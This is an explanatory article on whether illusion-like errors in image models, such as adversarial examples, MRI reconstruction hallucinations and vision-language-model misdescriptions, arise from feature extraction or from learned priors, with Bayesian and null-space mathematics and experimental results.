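# Where illusion-like errors in vision models come from: feature extraction or learned filling-in

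## How an image model reads features and fills in what is missing

Image models are programs, nearly all of them now neural networks, that take pictures as input or produce them as output. They sort photographs into categories, rebuild medical scans from raw scanner data and answer questions about what a picture shows. Some of their mistakes look much like failures of human perception. A change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make a model change its label for an image. A model can treat two patches of the same grey as different greys because their surroundings differ. A model asked about a photograph can describe an object that is not in it.

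An illusion-like error can start in two places. The model may have converted the picture into internal measurements badly, so that every later step works from a false or incomplete record. Or the measurements may be accurate but leave some content undetermined, and the model's learned expectations filled it in wrongly. Engineers call the internal measurements *features*, the stage that computes them *feature extraction*, and the part of the model that computes them the *encoder*. A model's *prior* is what it has learned to expect before it takes account of the present input, and *completion* is the use of the prior to supply content that the input does not determine.

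The distinction comes from the study of human vision. Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist, described seeing as unconscious inference, in which the brain uses past knowledge to work out what objects are probably there from the fragmentary data the eye provides. The psychologist Richard Gregory applied this idea to illusions. His *Knowledge in perception and illusion* (1997) separates illusions caused by disturbed signals in the eye and nerves from those caused by misapplied knowledge. It compares the Café wall, a pattern of offset tiles whose straight rows look like wedges, with the Müller-Lyer figure, in which arrowheads change the apparent length of a line. Both distort geometry, but Gregory attributed them to different causes. The Café wall effect disappears when the mortar lines are brighter than the light tiles or dimmer than the dark ones,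 which he took as evidence that it comes from neural signalling. He attributed the Müller-Lyer effect to rules of perspective misapplied to a flat drawing. He conceded that sorting illusions this way required "litmus test" criteria that hardly existed. Neural networks are easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can inspect and replace their parts.

### One scan through three models

A *classifier* gives an image a label. For one slice of a brain scan, a grid of 256 by 256 grey values, the label might be "lesion" or "no lesion". The early layers of the network compute simple local quantities, such as how sharply the brightness changes across a small window. Later layers combine these into responses to textures and shapes, producing a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. The final step multiplies that list by learned weights, adds a constant for each label and picks the label with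 the highest total. Convolutional networks, the classic design for this job, follow what *Beyond the Feedforward Model* (Koenig and He) calls the feedforward paradigm of vision, in which processing runs one way, from simple features to abstract ones. A prior can enter at the final step. If 95 of every 100 training scans showed no lesion, the constants will tend to favour "no lesion", and a slice with ambiguous features will get that label.

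The slice did not begin as a picture, though. An MRI scanner records samples of the image's spatial frequencies, and a *reconstruction network* turns those samples into a grid of greys. Scanning takes time, so there is a strong reason to record fewer samples than the image has unknowns. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, write the situation as

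$$g \approx H\theta + n,$$

where θ is the true image, H is what the imaging system does to it, n is noise and g is the recorded data. Much of the feature extraction happens in hardware here, because H fixes what the scanner measures at all. The network has to supply the rest from what its training images looked like. If the patient has an abnormality of a kind that the training set lacked, the network may well put something more ordinary in its place.

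A *vision-language model* (VLM) receives the finished slice and a written question, such as "Is there a lesion on the left side?" *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the popular approach, in which developers connect a pretrained language model to a vision encoder through a small translation network and then train the combination, usually on questions about pictures. The encoder cuts the slice into patches and computes a vector for each. The translation network converts these vectors into *visual tokens*, which are in the format that the language model uses for words. The language model processes the visual tokens, then the question, and writes an answer. The encoder varies by model. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) lists CLIP for the LLaVA models, SigLIP for Idefics3 and natively trained encoders for the Qwen family.

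Expectations can enter a VLM through both the image encoder and the language model. Image encoders such as CLIP and SigLIP learned from pictures paired with captions, so they best represent the things that captions mention. The language model learned from text what people usually write about brain scans, and it can produce a fluent answer from that alone. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) studied models in which the visual tokens come before the question and each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the question cannot affect what the visual tokens contain.

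### Likelihood and prior

Bayes' theorem gives the standard way to write down how a measurement and an expectation combine. Geisler and Kersten (2002), in *Illusions, perception and Bayes*, apply it to vision through an "ideal observer", a theoretical device that makes the best possible use of its data:

$$p(\text{scene} \mid \text{features}) \;\propto\; p(\text{features} \mid \text{scene}) \times p(\text{scene}).$$

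The left side is the *posterior*, the probability of each possible scene given what the observer measured. The first factor on the right is the *likelihood*, the probability that a given scene would have produced these measurements. The second is the prior. Vision needs both factors because different scenes can produce the same image. For example, a tilted circle and an upright ellipse can project to the same shape, so measuring that shape can't distinguish them.

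Grey patches have the same problem. The light a surface sends to the eye, its luminance, is the illumination multiplied by the surface's reflectance, the share of light it sends back. Corney and Lotto (2007) point out in *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?* that if both are on a scale from 0 to 1, a luminance of 0.7 is compatible with any reflectance from 0.7 to 1, and darker patches are compatible with a wider range. For example, a dark card (reflectance 0.4) in full light and a light card (reflectance 0.8) in half light both have a luminance of 0.4.

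Suppose a card could be either dark and in full light or light and in shade, and it is actually dark. The card's own pixels can't distinguish the two cases, but the surroundings help, because a shadow would have left a soft edge and there is none. Suppose also that a reliable encoder extracts features that would occur with probability 0.6 if the card were dark and 0.2 if it were light and in shade. With an even prior, the posterior probability that the card is dark is 75%, which favors the correct answer. An error in either the likelihoods or the prior can make the answer wrong.

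| | Likelihood (dark / light) | Prior (dark / light) | Product (dark / light) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sound | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.30 / 0.10 | dark, 75% |
| Measurement off | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.10 / 0.30 | light, 75% |
| Prior off | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.06 / 0.18 | light, 75% |

In the middle row, the encoder detects a shadow edge that does not exist. In the bottom row, the encoder works perfectly, but the model learned from pictures in which nine out of ten such patches were light cards in shade. The model gives the same wrong answer with the same confidence in both rows, so someone who saw only the output could not tell them apart.

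"Off" is a slightly unfair word for the bottom row, because if nine such patches in ten really are light cards, the prior is accurate in general and misleads only for this card. An error from the prior therefore need not be a malfunction. Brown and Friston (2012), in *Free-Energy and Illusions*, argue that in many human illusions, too, the percept is the best available inference and fails because an experimenter has built an improbable scene. The balance between the factors also shifts with the quality of the input. Geisler and Kersten describe motion illusions that grow at low contrast, where the retinal image is less reliable and an ideal observer gives more weight to its prior expectations.

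### Adversarial examples, illusions and hallucinations

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the model errs while a person's judgement stays the same. The usual method is to compute how the model's loss (its training measure of error) responds to each pixel, and to nudge every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, within a budget ε too small to notice. *Adversarial training* builds this attack into the learning process:

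$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

In adversarial training, the inner maximum searches for the most damaging small change δ to the image x, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights w so that the model f still gives the correct answer y. Sensitivity to small changes is best known in classifiers, but Bhadra and colleagues note it in reconstruction networks too, where imperceptible changes to the measurements can produce large changes in the picture. One possible cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap.

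*Visual illusion* is harder to define. Gregory restricted the term to systematic discrepancies between what people see and what rulers, photometers or clocks measure. Reeves and Pinna (2017), in *The Future of Perceptual Illusions*, accept this as the narrow sense but also allow a broader one that includes ambiguous figures such as the duck-rabbit. The narrow sense is the workable one for a model. A researcher gives the model the illusion figure and a *matched control*, which is the same figure without the elements that cause the illusion, and checks whether the model's output shifts in the same direction as human judgements.

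Most of this research uses a handful of figures. In simultaneous contrast, a grey square looks lighter on a dark background than an identical square does on a light one. In the Craik-O'Brien-Cornsweet illusion, two regions of equal luminance look unequally bright because the narrow border between them rises to a bright peak on one side and falls to a dark trough on the other. In the Kanizsa figure, discs with wedges cut out of them make people see a triangle whose sides are mostly missing from the drawing. Abutting gratings are two sets of parallel lines shifted against each other, and people see a border where the sets meet, though none is drawn. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc looks smaller among large discs than among small ones. In the Müller-Lyer figure, a line with outward-pointing fins looks longer than an equal line with inward-pointing fins.

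*Hallucination* has the least settled meaning. Bhadra and colleagues use it for a false structure that the prior produced and that the measurements could not have produced, while Veikherman and colleagues use it for any VLM answer inconsistent with the image, whatever the cause. The looser definition is safer for asking where errors come from, because the stricter one already includes the prior as the cause.

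### Input that leaves things open

Completion can add the most when the input is *sparse*, meaning that it leaves much of the image undetermined. The input may consist only of edges, as in a line drawing, where the surfaces between the contours could be any shade. It may also contain too few measurements, as in the shortened MRI scan. Bhadra and colleagues use the word in this technical sense. Even without noise, the data do not determine a single image, because some changes to the image (the null space) leave every measurement the same.

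In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from visual questions and found that leading VLMs often described them anyway. They call such a description a *mirage*, as distinct from a hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an image it did receive. Without an image, the encoder has nothing to get wrong, so the description seems to be almost pure completion. The model still has the question, though, and one like "What does this chest X-ray show?" considerably narrows the possible answers.

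### Three kinds of error and a test

Veikherman and colleagues open with a model that answers "green" when shown a red traffic light. If the encoder blurred the lamp into its housing, so that nothing in the features separated red from green, this would be an *extraction error*, in which the features misrepresent or lose what the input contained. If glare washed out the lamp in the photograph and the model filled in the colour it had seen most often, it would be a *completion error*, in which the prior supplies wrong content where the input leaves a gap, or overrides what the input did contain. If "red" was present in the features but the later layers did not use it, it would be a *utilisation error*. The Bayesian scheme does not include this third type, because an ideal observer uses everything it has measured.

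Completion errors can be hard to tell from utilisation errors, because a prior that overrides a visible red lamp also leaves good evidence unused. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites work by Lietzow and colleagues that traced such overriding to particular attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The pattern across many wrong answers helps somewhat in telling the two apart. A drift towards whatever was common in training suggests that the prior displaced the evidence, while the lack of such a drift suggests that the evidence never reached the output. Veikherman and colleagues avoid the difficulty by asking only whether the evidence is absent from the representations or present and unused, but this puts the blurred lamp and the lamp lost in glare in the same class.

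Replacing one stage of the model while keeping the other fixed can show which stage caused an error. In the grey-card table, a working encoder corrects the middle row but not the bottom row, and an accurate prior corrects the bottom row but not the middle one. The test is reliable only if the replacement is itself accurate. If the middle row keeps its faulty measurement but gets a prior that favours dark cards nine to one, the products become 0.18 and 0.06, and the model answers "dark" with 75% confidence. That answer is correct even though the encoder is still faulty, so a change that corrects the answer does not by itself identify the part that was at fault.

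A more basic difficulty is that feature extraction and filling-in may not be separable. Feature extraction is a stage of the model, while a prior is a kind of information, which that stage can contain. Older reconstruction methods put the prior in a separate term. They minimised the sum of the misfit to the data and a penalty on implausible images, and an engineer could adjust the weight on the penalty. A network trained end to end has no such weight to adjust. Bhadra and colleagues describe its prior as implicit in the distribution of the training data and the layout of the network. The same problem arises in brains. Koenig and He describe long-term priors as embedded in the synapses of the visual pathways, and Brown and Friston suggest that evolution built some into the anatomy of the visual cortex.

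Simultaneous contrast is hard to classify as either feature extraction or learned filling-in. Adelson's *Lightness Perception and Lightness Illusions* describes cells that compare the luminance at one point with that of its neighbours. This comparison can help explain the effect, and it sounds like plain feature extraction. Corney and Lotto attribute the effect to past experience of how surfaces and lighting go together. Both explanations may be right, since the experience could be stored as a local comparison.

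In practice, researchers choose a layer, count everything before it as extraction, and test there. The test is often a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read information from the model's internal activity. The choice of layer varies between studies. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* reads the last layer of the vision encoder, while Veikherman and colleagues read the visual tokens inside the language model. If the translation network between these two points drops a detail, that detail counts as encoded but unused under the first choice and as never encoded under the second.

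## The mathematics of splitting an error into measured and filled-in parts

An error divides exactly into a measured part and a filled-in part in one well-studied setting, the reconstruction of an image from too few linear measurements. "Linear" means that each measurement is a weighted sum of the pixels. Mathematicians call the task an *inverse problem*, because they know how an image produces data and have to work backwards from the data to the image. The shortened MRI scan is the standard case. In the letters that most of this literature uses, the imaging equation from the previous section becomes

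$$y = Ax + e,$$

where x lists the N unknown pixel values, y lists the m measurements, e is noise, and each row of A holds the weights for one measurement. In a shortened scan, m is smaller than N. Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, give typical figures for MRI. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 unknowns. A scanner that records a quarter of the frequencies supplies 16,384 measurements, which leaves 49,152 independent ways to change the image without changing the data at all.

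### Measurement space and null space

Those invisible changes make up the null space of A, the set of all z for which Az = 0. The directions perpendicular to it make up the *measurement space*. Every image can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a piece from each space.

The *pseudoinverse*, written A⁺, finds the pieces. It takes the data and returns the smallest image (in the sense of the sum of squared pixel values) that fits them as well as possible. That image never has a null-space piece, because adding one would make the image larger without improving the fit. Measuring an image and then applying the pseudoinverse therefore keeps the measured piece and drops the rest:

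$$x_{\text{meas}} = A^{+}Ax, \qquad x_{\text{null}} = x - A^{+}Ax.$$

The same operation splits an error, since the difference between an estimate and the truth is itself a list of pixel values.

For example, suppose a sensor measures only the sum of two pixels, so A = [1, 1]. The null space consists of the multiples of (1, −1), because raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged. If the true values are (3, 1), the sensor measures 4, and a method whose prior favors equal pixels estimates (2, 2). The error is (−1, 1), which lies entirely in the null space.

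Now suppose the sensor wrongly reads 5. The same method answers (2.5, 2.5), and its error is

$$(-0.5,\ 1.5) = (0.5,\ 0.5) + (-1,\ 1).$$

The bad reading caused the (0.5, 0.5) part of the error, which lies in the measurement space. The (−1, 1) part is the same null-space error as before. Repairing the sensor would remove only the measurement-space part, and a better prior would remove only the null-space part. No split this clean is available for general vision models.

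### Hallucination maps

Bhadra and colleagues turned the split into a pair of pictures that a researcher can look at. Write x̂ for the estimate. The *measurement-space hallucination map* is the measured piece of the estimate minus what the pseudoinverse recovers from the data. The *null-space hallucination map* compares the estimate's null-space piece with the true one:

$$\hat{x}^{HM}_{\text{meas}} = \hat{x}_{\text{meas}} - A_P^{+}y, \qquad \hat{x}^{HM}_{\text{null}} = \mathbb{1}(\hat{x}_{\text{null}}) \odot (\hat{x}_{\text{null}} - x_{\text{null}}).$$

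The mask 𝟙 is 1 at pixels where the estimate has some null-space content and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The subscript P marks a truncated pseudoinverse.

These maps show less of the error than the plain split does. In the two-pixel case with the bad reading, both are blank. The measurement-space map is blank because the estimate (2.5, 2.5) fits the false reading of 5 perfectly, and the null-space map is blank because the estimate itself has no null-space content. Bhadra and colleagues designed the mask to give this result for the pseudoinverse solution, which here is (2.5, 2.5). That solution uses no prior, so they wanted it to count as free of hallucination. With a prior that makes the right-hand pixel brighter by 2, a correct reading of 4 would give the estimate (1, 3), and the null-space map would show (−2, 2).

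The measurement-space map can also flag an improvement. Given the false reading of 5, a method that has learned that totals are usually 4 might answer (2, 2). The map would show (−0.5, −0.5), although the answer has moved closer to the truth. Bhadra and colleagues warn that this map partly reflects how different methods handle noise, so it does not isolate the prior. Noise also limits one proposed remedy, the null-space shuttle, which lets a network change only the unmeasured part of an image. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) points out that this also stops the network from removing noise from the measured part.

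The truncation deals with what a system measures only weakly. Suppose the two pixels have a second sensor that reports the first pixel plus 1.01 times the second. The system then has two equations for two unknowns, so strictly speaking the null space is gone. True pixel values of (3, 1) produce readings of 4 and 4.01. If the second sensor is off by 0.02 and reads 4.03, solving the equations exactly gives (1, 3). The second sensor distinguishes the pixels so weakly that undoing the measurement multiplies some of the noise by about 200.

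A *singular value decomposition* lists the directions in which an image can vary, together with the strength (the singular value) with which the system measures each. The pseudoinverse divides by these strengths, so a very small one turns slight noise into a large false pattern. The truncated pseudoinverse keeps the P best-measured directions and moves the others into a "generalised" null space. The cutoff depends on how much amplified noise a researcher will accept, so the border between measured and filled-in parts is partly a choice. Bhadra and colleagues did not have to choose a cutoff in their tests, because their simulated scanner measured each frequency either fully or not at all, and they used the ordinary pseudoinverse.

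Those tests used a scanner that recorded a third of the frequencies. Bhadra and colleagues trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that takes in a flawed image and returns a corrected one, on 2,500 brain scans of adults. They compared it with two methods that learn nothing from training images: one penalises variation in brightness between neighbouring pixels (total variation), and the other fits an untrained network to each scan separately. The test images were 69 further adult scans and 69 scans from a study of children with epilepsy. In the regions that the null-space maps flagged, they measured how closely each reconstruction matched the truth, using an index of structural similarity (SSIM) on which 1 means identical. The medians were:

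| Test scans | U-Net | Total variation | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Children | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The learned prior helped a good deal on the kind of scan it was learned from, but most of that advantage disappeared on the children's scans. There, the U-Net also produced distinct false structures that the other methods did not. Both results would be expected from a prior that doesn't fit the data. However, the children's scans also came from different machines, so the comparison does not show that anatomy alone was responsible.

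A different result supports the maps themselves. Bhadra and colleagues distorted the phase of the test data to imitate an inaccurate model of the scanner, and one false structure appeared in the reconstructions from all three methods. The structure was visible in an ordinary error map but not in the null-space map, which is correct because the prior did not cause it.

The null-space map can be computed only if the true object is known, which seriously limits its practical use. The measurement-space map needs only the data, but the data by definition contain no information about the true null-space piece. A researcher can use a complete scan as the true object, then discard two thirds of the data and reconstruct from the rest, but a radiologist who has only the shortened scan can't do this. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*,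 add that developers often lack the exact matrix A for a commercial scanner, that decomposing it can require more memory than a computer has, and that there is no general rule for setting the threshold above which a spot on the map counts as a false feature.

### How filling in creates adversarial sensitivity

The false content in null-space errors comes from the prior, but the trigger can still be in the data. Bhadra and colleagues attribute these errors solely to the prior, but a network computes its filled-in content from the measurements, and a tiny change in the measurements may switch it from one filling to another. Gottschling and colleagues proved that a method that is too accurate must behave this way.

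Let Ψ be any reconstruction method, and let x and x′ be two images. Suppose that Ψ recovers both to within a small distance η, and that their data are also within η of each other:

$$\|\Psi(Ax)-x\|<\eta,\qquad \|\Psi(Ax')-x'\|<\eta,\qquad \|Ax-Ax'\|\le\eta.$$

The direct distance between x and x′ cannot exceed the length of a detour through the two reconstructions, so

$$\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|x-\Psi(Ax)\| + \|\Psi(Ax)-\Psi(Ax')\| + \|\Psi(Ax')-x'\| \;<\; 2\eta + \|\Psi(Ax)-\Psi(Ax')\|.$$

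The two reconstructions therefore differ by more than ‖x − x′‖ − 2η, while the data differ by at most η. Write L^ε for the largest ratio of change in the answer to change in the data, over all data changes no bigger than ε. Then for any ε of at least η,

$$L^{\varepsilon}(\Psi, Ax) \;\ge\; \frac{\|x-x'\|-2\eta}{\varepsilon}.$$

If the images are far apart but their data nearly coincide, this number is large. Gottschling and colleagues show that for a continuous method the bound also holds for all data in a small ball around Ax.

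A single sensor with A = [1, 1.01] illustrates the bound. It reads 4.01 for the image (3, 1) and 4.03 for the image (1, 3). A method that recovers both images correctly must change its answer by √8, or about 2.83, when the reading changes by 0.02, a ratio of about 141. Allowing an error of 0.02 on each image lowers the bound only slightly, to (2.83 − 0.04)/0.02, or about 139.

The pseudoinverse is stable on the same two readings, but it gets both images wrong. It returns roughly (1.985, 2.005) and (1.995, 2.015), which differ by only about 0.014, and each is wrong by about 1.4. Stability and accuracy conflict here because the two readings differ slightly, and an accurate method has to amplify that small difference greatly to recover both images. If the readings were identical, no method could recover both, and there would be no conflict.

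An adversarial example, in which a tiny change to the input changes the output, is not enough to show that feature extraction is at fault. In this example, the sensor responds smoothly and works perfectly. The sensitivity comes from the later stage, which has learned a prior concentrated on two particular images and uses a difference of 0.02 in the sensor's reading to choose between them. Changing the reading by that amount can therefore produce an adversarial example whose false content comes from the prior. Other adversarial examples may have a different cause, since an encoder can also respond steeply to small changes in its input.

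Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a network trained to recover a brain image both with and without a small tumour. The tumour had a size (norm) of 0.4 in the image but only 0.0056 in the data, because the scanner sampled mainly low frequencies and the tumour had almost no low-frequency content. One slight change to the data made the network add a tumour that was not there, and another made it remove the real one. A more traditional method, which uses a fixed assumption that images are sparse, did not have this instability, but it also failed to show the tumour.

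Even without an attacker, ordinary random noise has a nonzero chance of changing the data in a damaging way, because the bound holds throughout a ball of data. The basic theorem does not give the size of the ball, though, so the probability could be minute. Gottschling and colleagues also argue that typical training sets will contain suitable pairs of images, given how large the null space is. But when Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, searched more than 16,500 brain slices, simulating a scan eight times faster than normal, they found no two whose data were close enough for the difference to pass as noise, and had to construct such pairs. The theorem does not require the images to be in the training set, so it still applies to a constructed pair if the method recovers both images.

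One safeguard is to require *consistency*, meaning that measuring the reconstruction must reproduce the original data. This prevents errors in the measurement space but not in the null space. Gottschling and colleagues point out that a method that recovered both images perfectly would be consistent on both and still unstable.

Making the method stable does not remove false details either. Iagaru and colleagues consider the *feasible set*, which contains every realistic image that could have produced a given reading within the noise. The width of this set is the distance between its two most distant members, and no method can have a worst-case error below half that width. For example, the sensor that reports a plain sum gives 4 for both (3, 1) and (1, 3). If these are the only realistic images, the answer (2, 2) is wrong by 1.41 whichever is true. This is the smallest possible worst-case error,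 but (2, 2) never occurs. A method restricted to realistic output has to pick one of the two, and it is wrong by 2.83 whenever the other is true. Iagaru and colleagues prove more generally that any method that gives realistic, consistent answers without spreading them over the alternatives will invent or omit some details of up to half the width of the feasible set. They conclude that adding noise during training, a common precaution, does not protect against such errors. Only better measurements, or a justified narrowing of what counts as realistic, can shrink the set.

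### Measured rates of false detail in reconstructed images

Iagaru and colleagues tested the link between ambiguity and invented content on handwritten digits. They shrank the images from 28 to 12 pixels a side and trained networks to restore them, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. With no noise, the network restored the first 100 test images almost perfectly, including digits it had never seen. Networks trained with noise made false restorations, such as turning a 4 into a 9, and made more of them at the higher noise level. All the networks were missing the same digits from training, but this caused no visible damage as long as the shrunken image still determined the digit. Errors appeared once noise made different digits hard to tell apart. The evidence is modest because the counts rest on visual inspection of 100 images, but the errors closely fit the definition of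 a completion error.

Iagaru and colleagues took lesions and other details from brain scans in fastMRI, a public collection of raw MRI data. They kept only each detail's null-space part at eightfold acceleration and blended it into another scan. The new image had nearly the same data as the old one, so if it still looked realistic, either could have been the true image. Added blood vessels and a pineal cyst passed this test, and a standard U-Net showed neither. A larger mass did not clearly pass, because too much of it lay in the measurement space and its null-space part looked quite different from the original. Whether a method can miss a lesion without contradicting the data therefore depends on the lesion's shape as well as on the scanner. The researchers then swapped the central ventricle, a fluid-filled cavity, between scans to make 2,000 pairs and kept 1,686 after quality checks. The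 U-Net's worst error on a pair was of the same order as the difference between the two images and usually well above the theoretical minimum, and its output typically matched neither image.

Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, searched for tiny changes to the scanner data that would make a network add a short white line to the middle of the image and leave the rest unchanged. They tested a U-Net and the End-to-End VarNet, both trained on fastMRI. To check that the changes were slight, they also reconstructed images from the original and altered data with a plain inverse Fourier transform, which has no learned prior. Those pairs of images were almost identical, with an average SSIM of 1.00 after rounding. The networks' outputs differed much more in some cases. Average SSIM between the original and altered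 reconstructions was 0.68 for the U-Net on brain scans and 0.82 to 0.95 on knees. For the VarNet it was 0.98 on brains and 0.93 on knees.

The inverse transform serves as a control, showing that the altered data carried no visible line and that the networks amplified the change. This agrees with Gottschling and colleagues' account but does not prove it, because a network could be highly sensitive to small input changes for reasons unrelated to the null space. A short line alone would be unlikely to lower the SSIM to 0.68, so the attack probably disturbed the rest of the brain image too. Buğday and colleagues acknowledge that published results conflict on whether older, unlearned methods resist such attacks better. One group that designed attacks specifically for those methods found them vulnerable as well.

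Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration measured how often false features occur without an attacker. Their method, sFRC, compares small patches of a reconstruction with the same patches of a full-data reference, one spatial-frequency band at a time. It flags a patch if the two stop agreeing at a frequency below a set threshold. The researchers set this threshold from examples that experts had marked or, for MRI, from Bhadra and colleagues' maps.

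In one test, networks enlarged CT images by a factor of four. They were trained on six patients' scans, reconstructed in a smooth style, and tested on 188 images of another patient, divided into 12,032 patches. For the first network, sFRC flagged 3.7% of patches in the smooth style and 6.5% in a sharper style the network had not been trained on. A more advanced network scored better on the usual measures of image quality, but sFRC flagged slightly more of its patches, 4.2% and 7.5%. Kc and colleagues acknowledge that some of the increase may be false alarms.

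The MRI test covered four children's scans, or 196 patches, and its results call for some care:

| Reconstruction | Share of full data | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse Fourier transform | about 100% | 1.0% |
| Inverse Fourier transform | 50% | 11.2% |
| Inverse Fourier transform | 33% | 30.6% |
| U-Net | 33% | 21.9% |
| Total variation | 33% | 21.4% |

The inverse Fourier transform has the highest rate, but it has no learned prior and so cannot hallucinate in Bhadra and colleagues' sense. Its flagged patches must contain the ordinary artefacts of missing data. The U-Net's 21.9% therefore measures how often its output disagrees locally with the truth, and completion errors account for an unknown part of that. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) defines hallucination more strictly, as meaningful-looking content that the measurements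 do not support, and does not automatically count blur or missing texture. The rate would presumably be lower under that definition. The table still shows that the U-Net repaired only some of the damage from discarding two thirds of the data, although its pictures looked clean.

The same caution applies to a clinical figure that Iagaru and colleagues quote from another group's study of Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning reconstruction for faster brain MRI. New artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences, although 94.5% had good or fair image quality. Some of the artefacts could have passed for lesions, but the 84.8% figure covers all new artefacts, not only invented anatomy.

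Better figures would require radiologists to examine the reconstructions, and few studies include that step. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) reviewed 263 studies, of which 63 reported how much they had shortened the scan. Of the 14 that accelerated the scan at least eightfold, when the prior must fill in the most, nine recorded no assessment by a human reader.

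### Why the split fails for a nonlinear encoder

The exact split depends on A being linear. If a change to one image is invisible to a linear system, that change and any multiple of it are invisible for every image. The invisible changes therefore form a fixed space that a researcher can compute once and subtract.

The encoder of a classifier or a vision-language model has neither property. Take an encoder that outputs the larger of two pixels, an operation that many convolutional networks use. For the image (3, 1) it outputs 3. Raising the second pixel by 1 leaves the output unchanged, but raising it by 3 gives (3, 4) and an output of 4. For the image (1, 3), any increase in the second pixel changes the output, while small changes to the first pixel have no effect. The encoder therefore has no single null space, and no perpendicular space to go with it. An error of (2, 0) would leave the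 output unchanged if the true image were (1, 3) but would change it if the true image were (3, 1). A researcher can approximate the encoder by a linear map near one image and compute that map's null space, but the result describes only small changes to that image.

The feasible set can still be defined when measurements are nonlinear, which is why Iagaru and colleagues extended their theory to that case. When the measured value is 3, the set contains every realistic image whose larger pixel is 3. The set's width limits how much any later stage could recover, so it can show that some error was unavoidable, but it does not divide a particular error into measured and filled-in parts. The set is also harder to estimate in the nonlinear case, because their technique of pasting in hidden details needs a known linear A. The alternative is to search a large collection for different images with nearly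 identical measurements, which had already failed for whole brain scans.

The argument for instability carries over more easily, because the step through the two reconstructions never used linearity. With the encoder's features in place of Ax, a later stage must still be steep if it gives very different outputs for two images with nearly the same features. For a classifier, the outputs would be the scores for each label, since the label itself always changes abruptly somewhere.

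The argument cannot determine whether a trained encoder's error comes from the measurement or the prior. In an MRI scanner, physics and the scanning schedule determine which differences nearly vanish from the data, and the prior is applied afterwards. A trained encoder can contain a prior itself, so when two images end up with almost the same features, the encoder may have dropped the difference because little in its training data required distinguishing them.

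## Adversarial examples in experiments that change the features

Researchers can change the features an image encoder learns by changing its training data or its capacity to store features. If adversarial examples appear or disappear with such changes while the rest of the set-up stays fixed, feature extraction very likely helps cause them. The experiments below use classifiers and toy networks, so they have little bearing on reconstruction methods whose sensitivity comes from switching between two ways of filling in an image.

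### Training on patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that photographs contain patterns that people cannot see but that predict the label. In their account, classifiers learn these patterns because they are useful, and adversarial attacks work by altering them. Researchers had previously treated adversarial examples mainly as accidents, caused by chance patterns in the training set or by the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

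Their definitions are simplest for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any rule that turns an image x into a number. It is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label, and *robust* if it still does after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

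A *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose one measurement of an image averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. Classifying by its sign alone mislabels about 16% of animals. A second measurement averages +0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.001, so classifying by its sign is almost always correct. A classifier trained only for accuracy should therefore rely on the second measurement. But an attacker who lowers that measurement by 0.02 gives a typical cat the value of a typical dog, and nobody looking at the picture would notice the change.

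To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove them. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and a network that had gone through adversarial training. To build a substitute for each training photograph, they took an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until the network's last layer of features matched those of the original, then gave it the original's label. Because the starting photograph was random, features the adversarially trained network did not use carried almost no information about the label. A new network given standard training on these substitutes classified real test photographs well and kept some of its accuracy under attack. When the researchers built the substitutes using a network with standard training, a new network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.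 Both new networks were trained the same way, so the difference in robustness had to come from the images.

In the second experiment, the researchers changed each photograph very slightly so that an ordinary classifier gave it a wrong label, then relabelled the photograph to match. A person would see photographs of dogs labelled "horse". The researchers trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on untouched photographs with true labels.

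| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, wrong labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, one fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. If every dog in the training set has the label "horse", a network that learns from the visible animal will call real dogs horses and score close to zero. Instead, the networks classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. They must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for real horses.

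### Objections to the 2019 experiments

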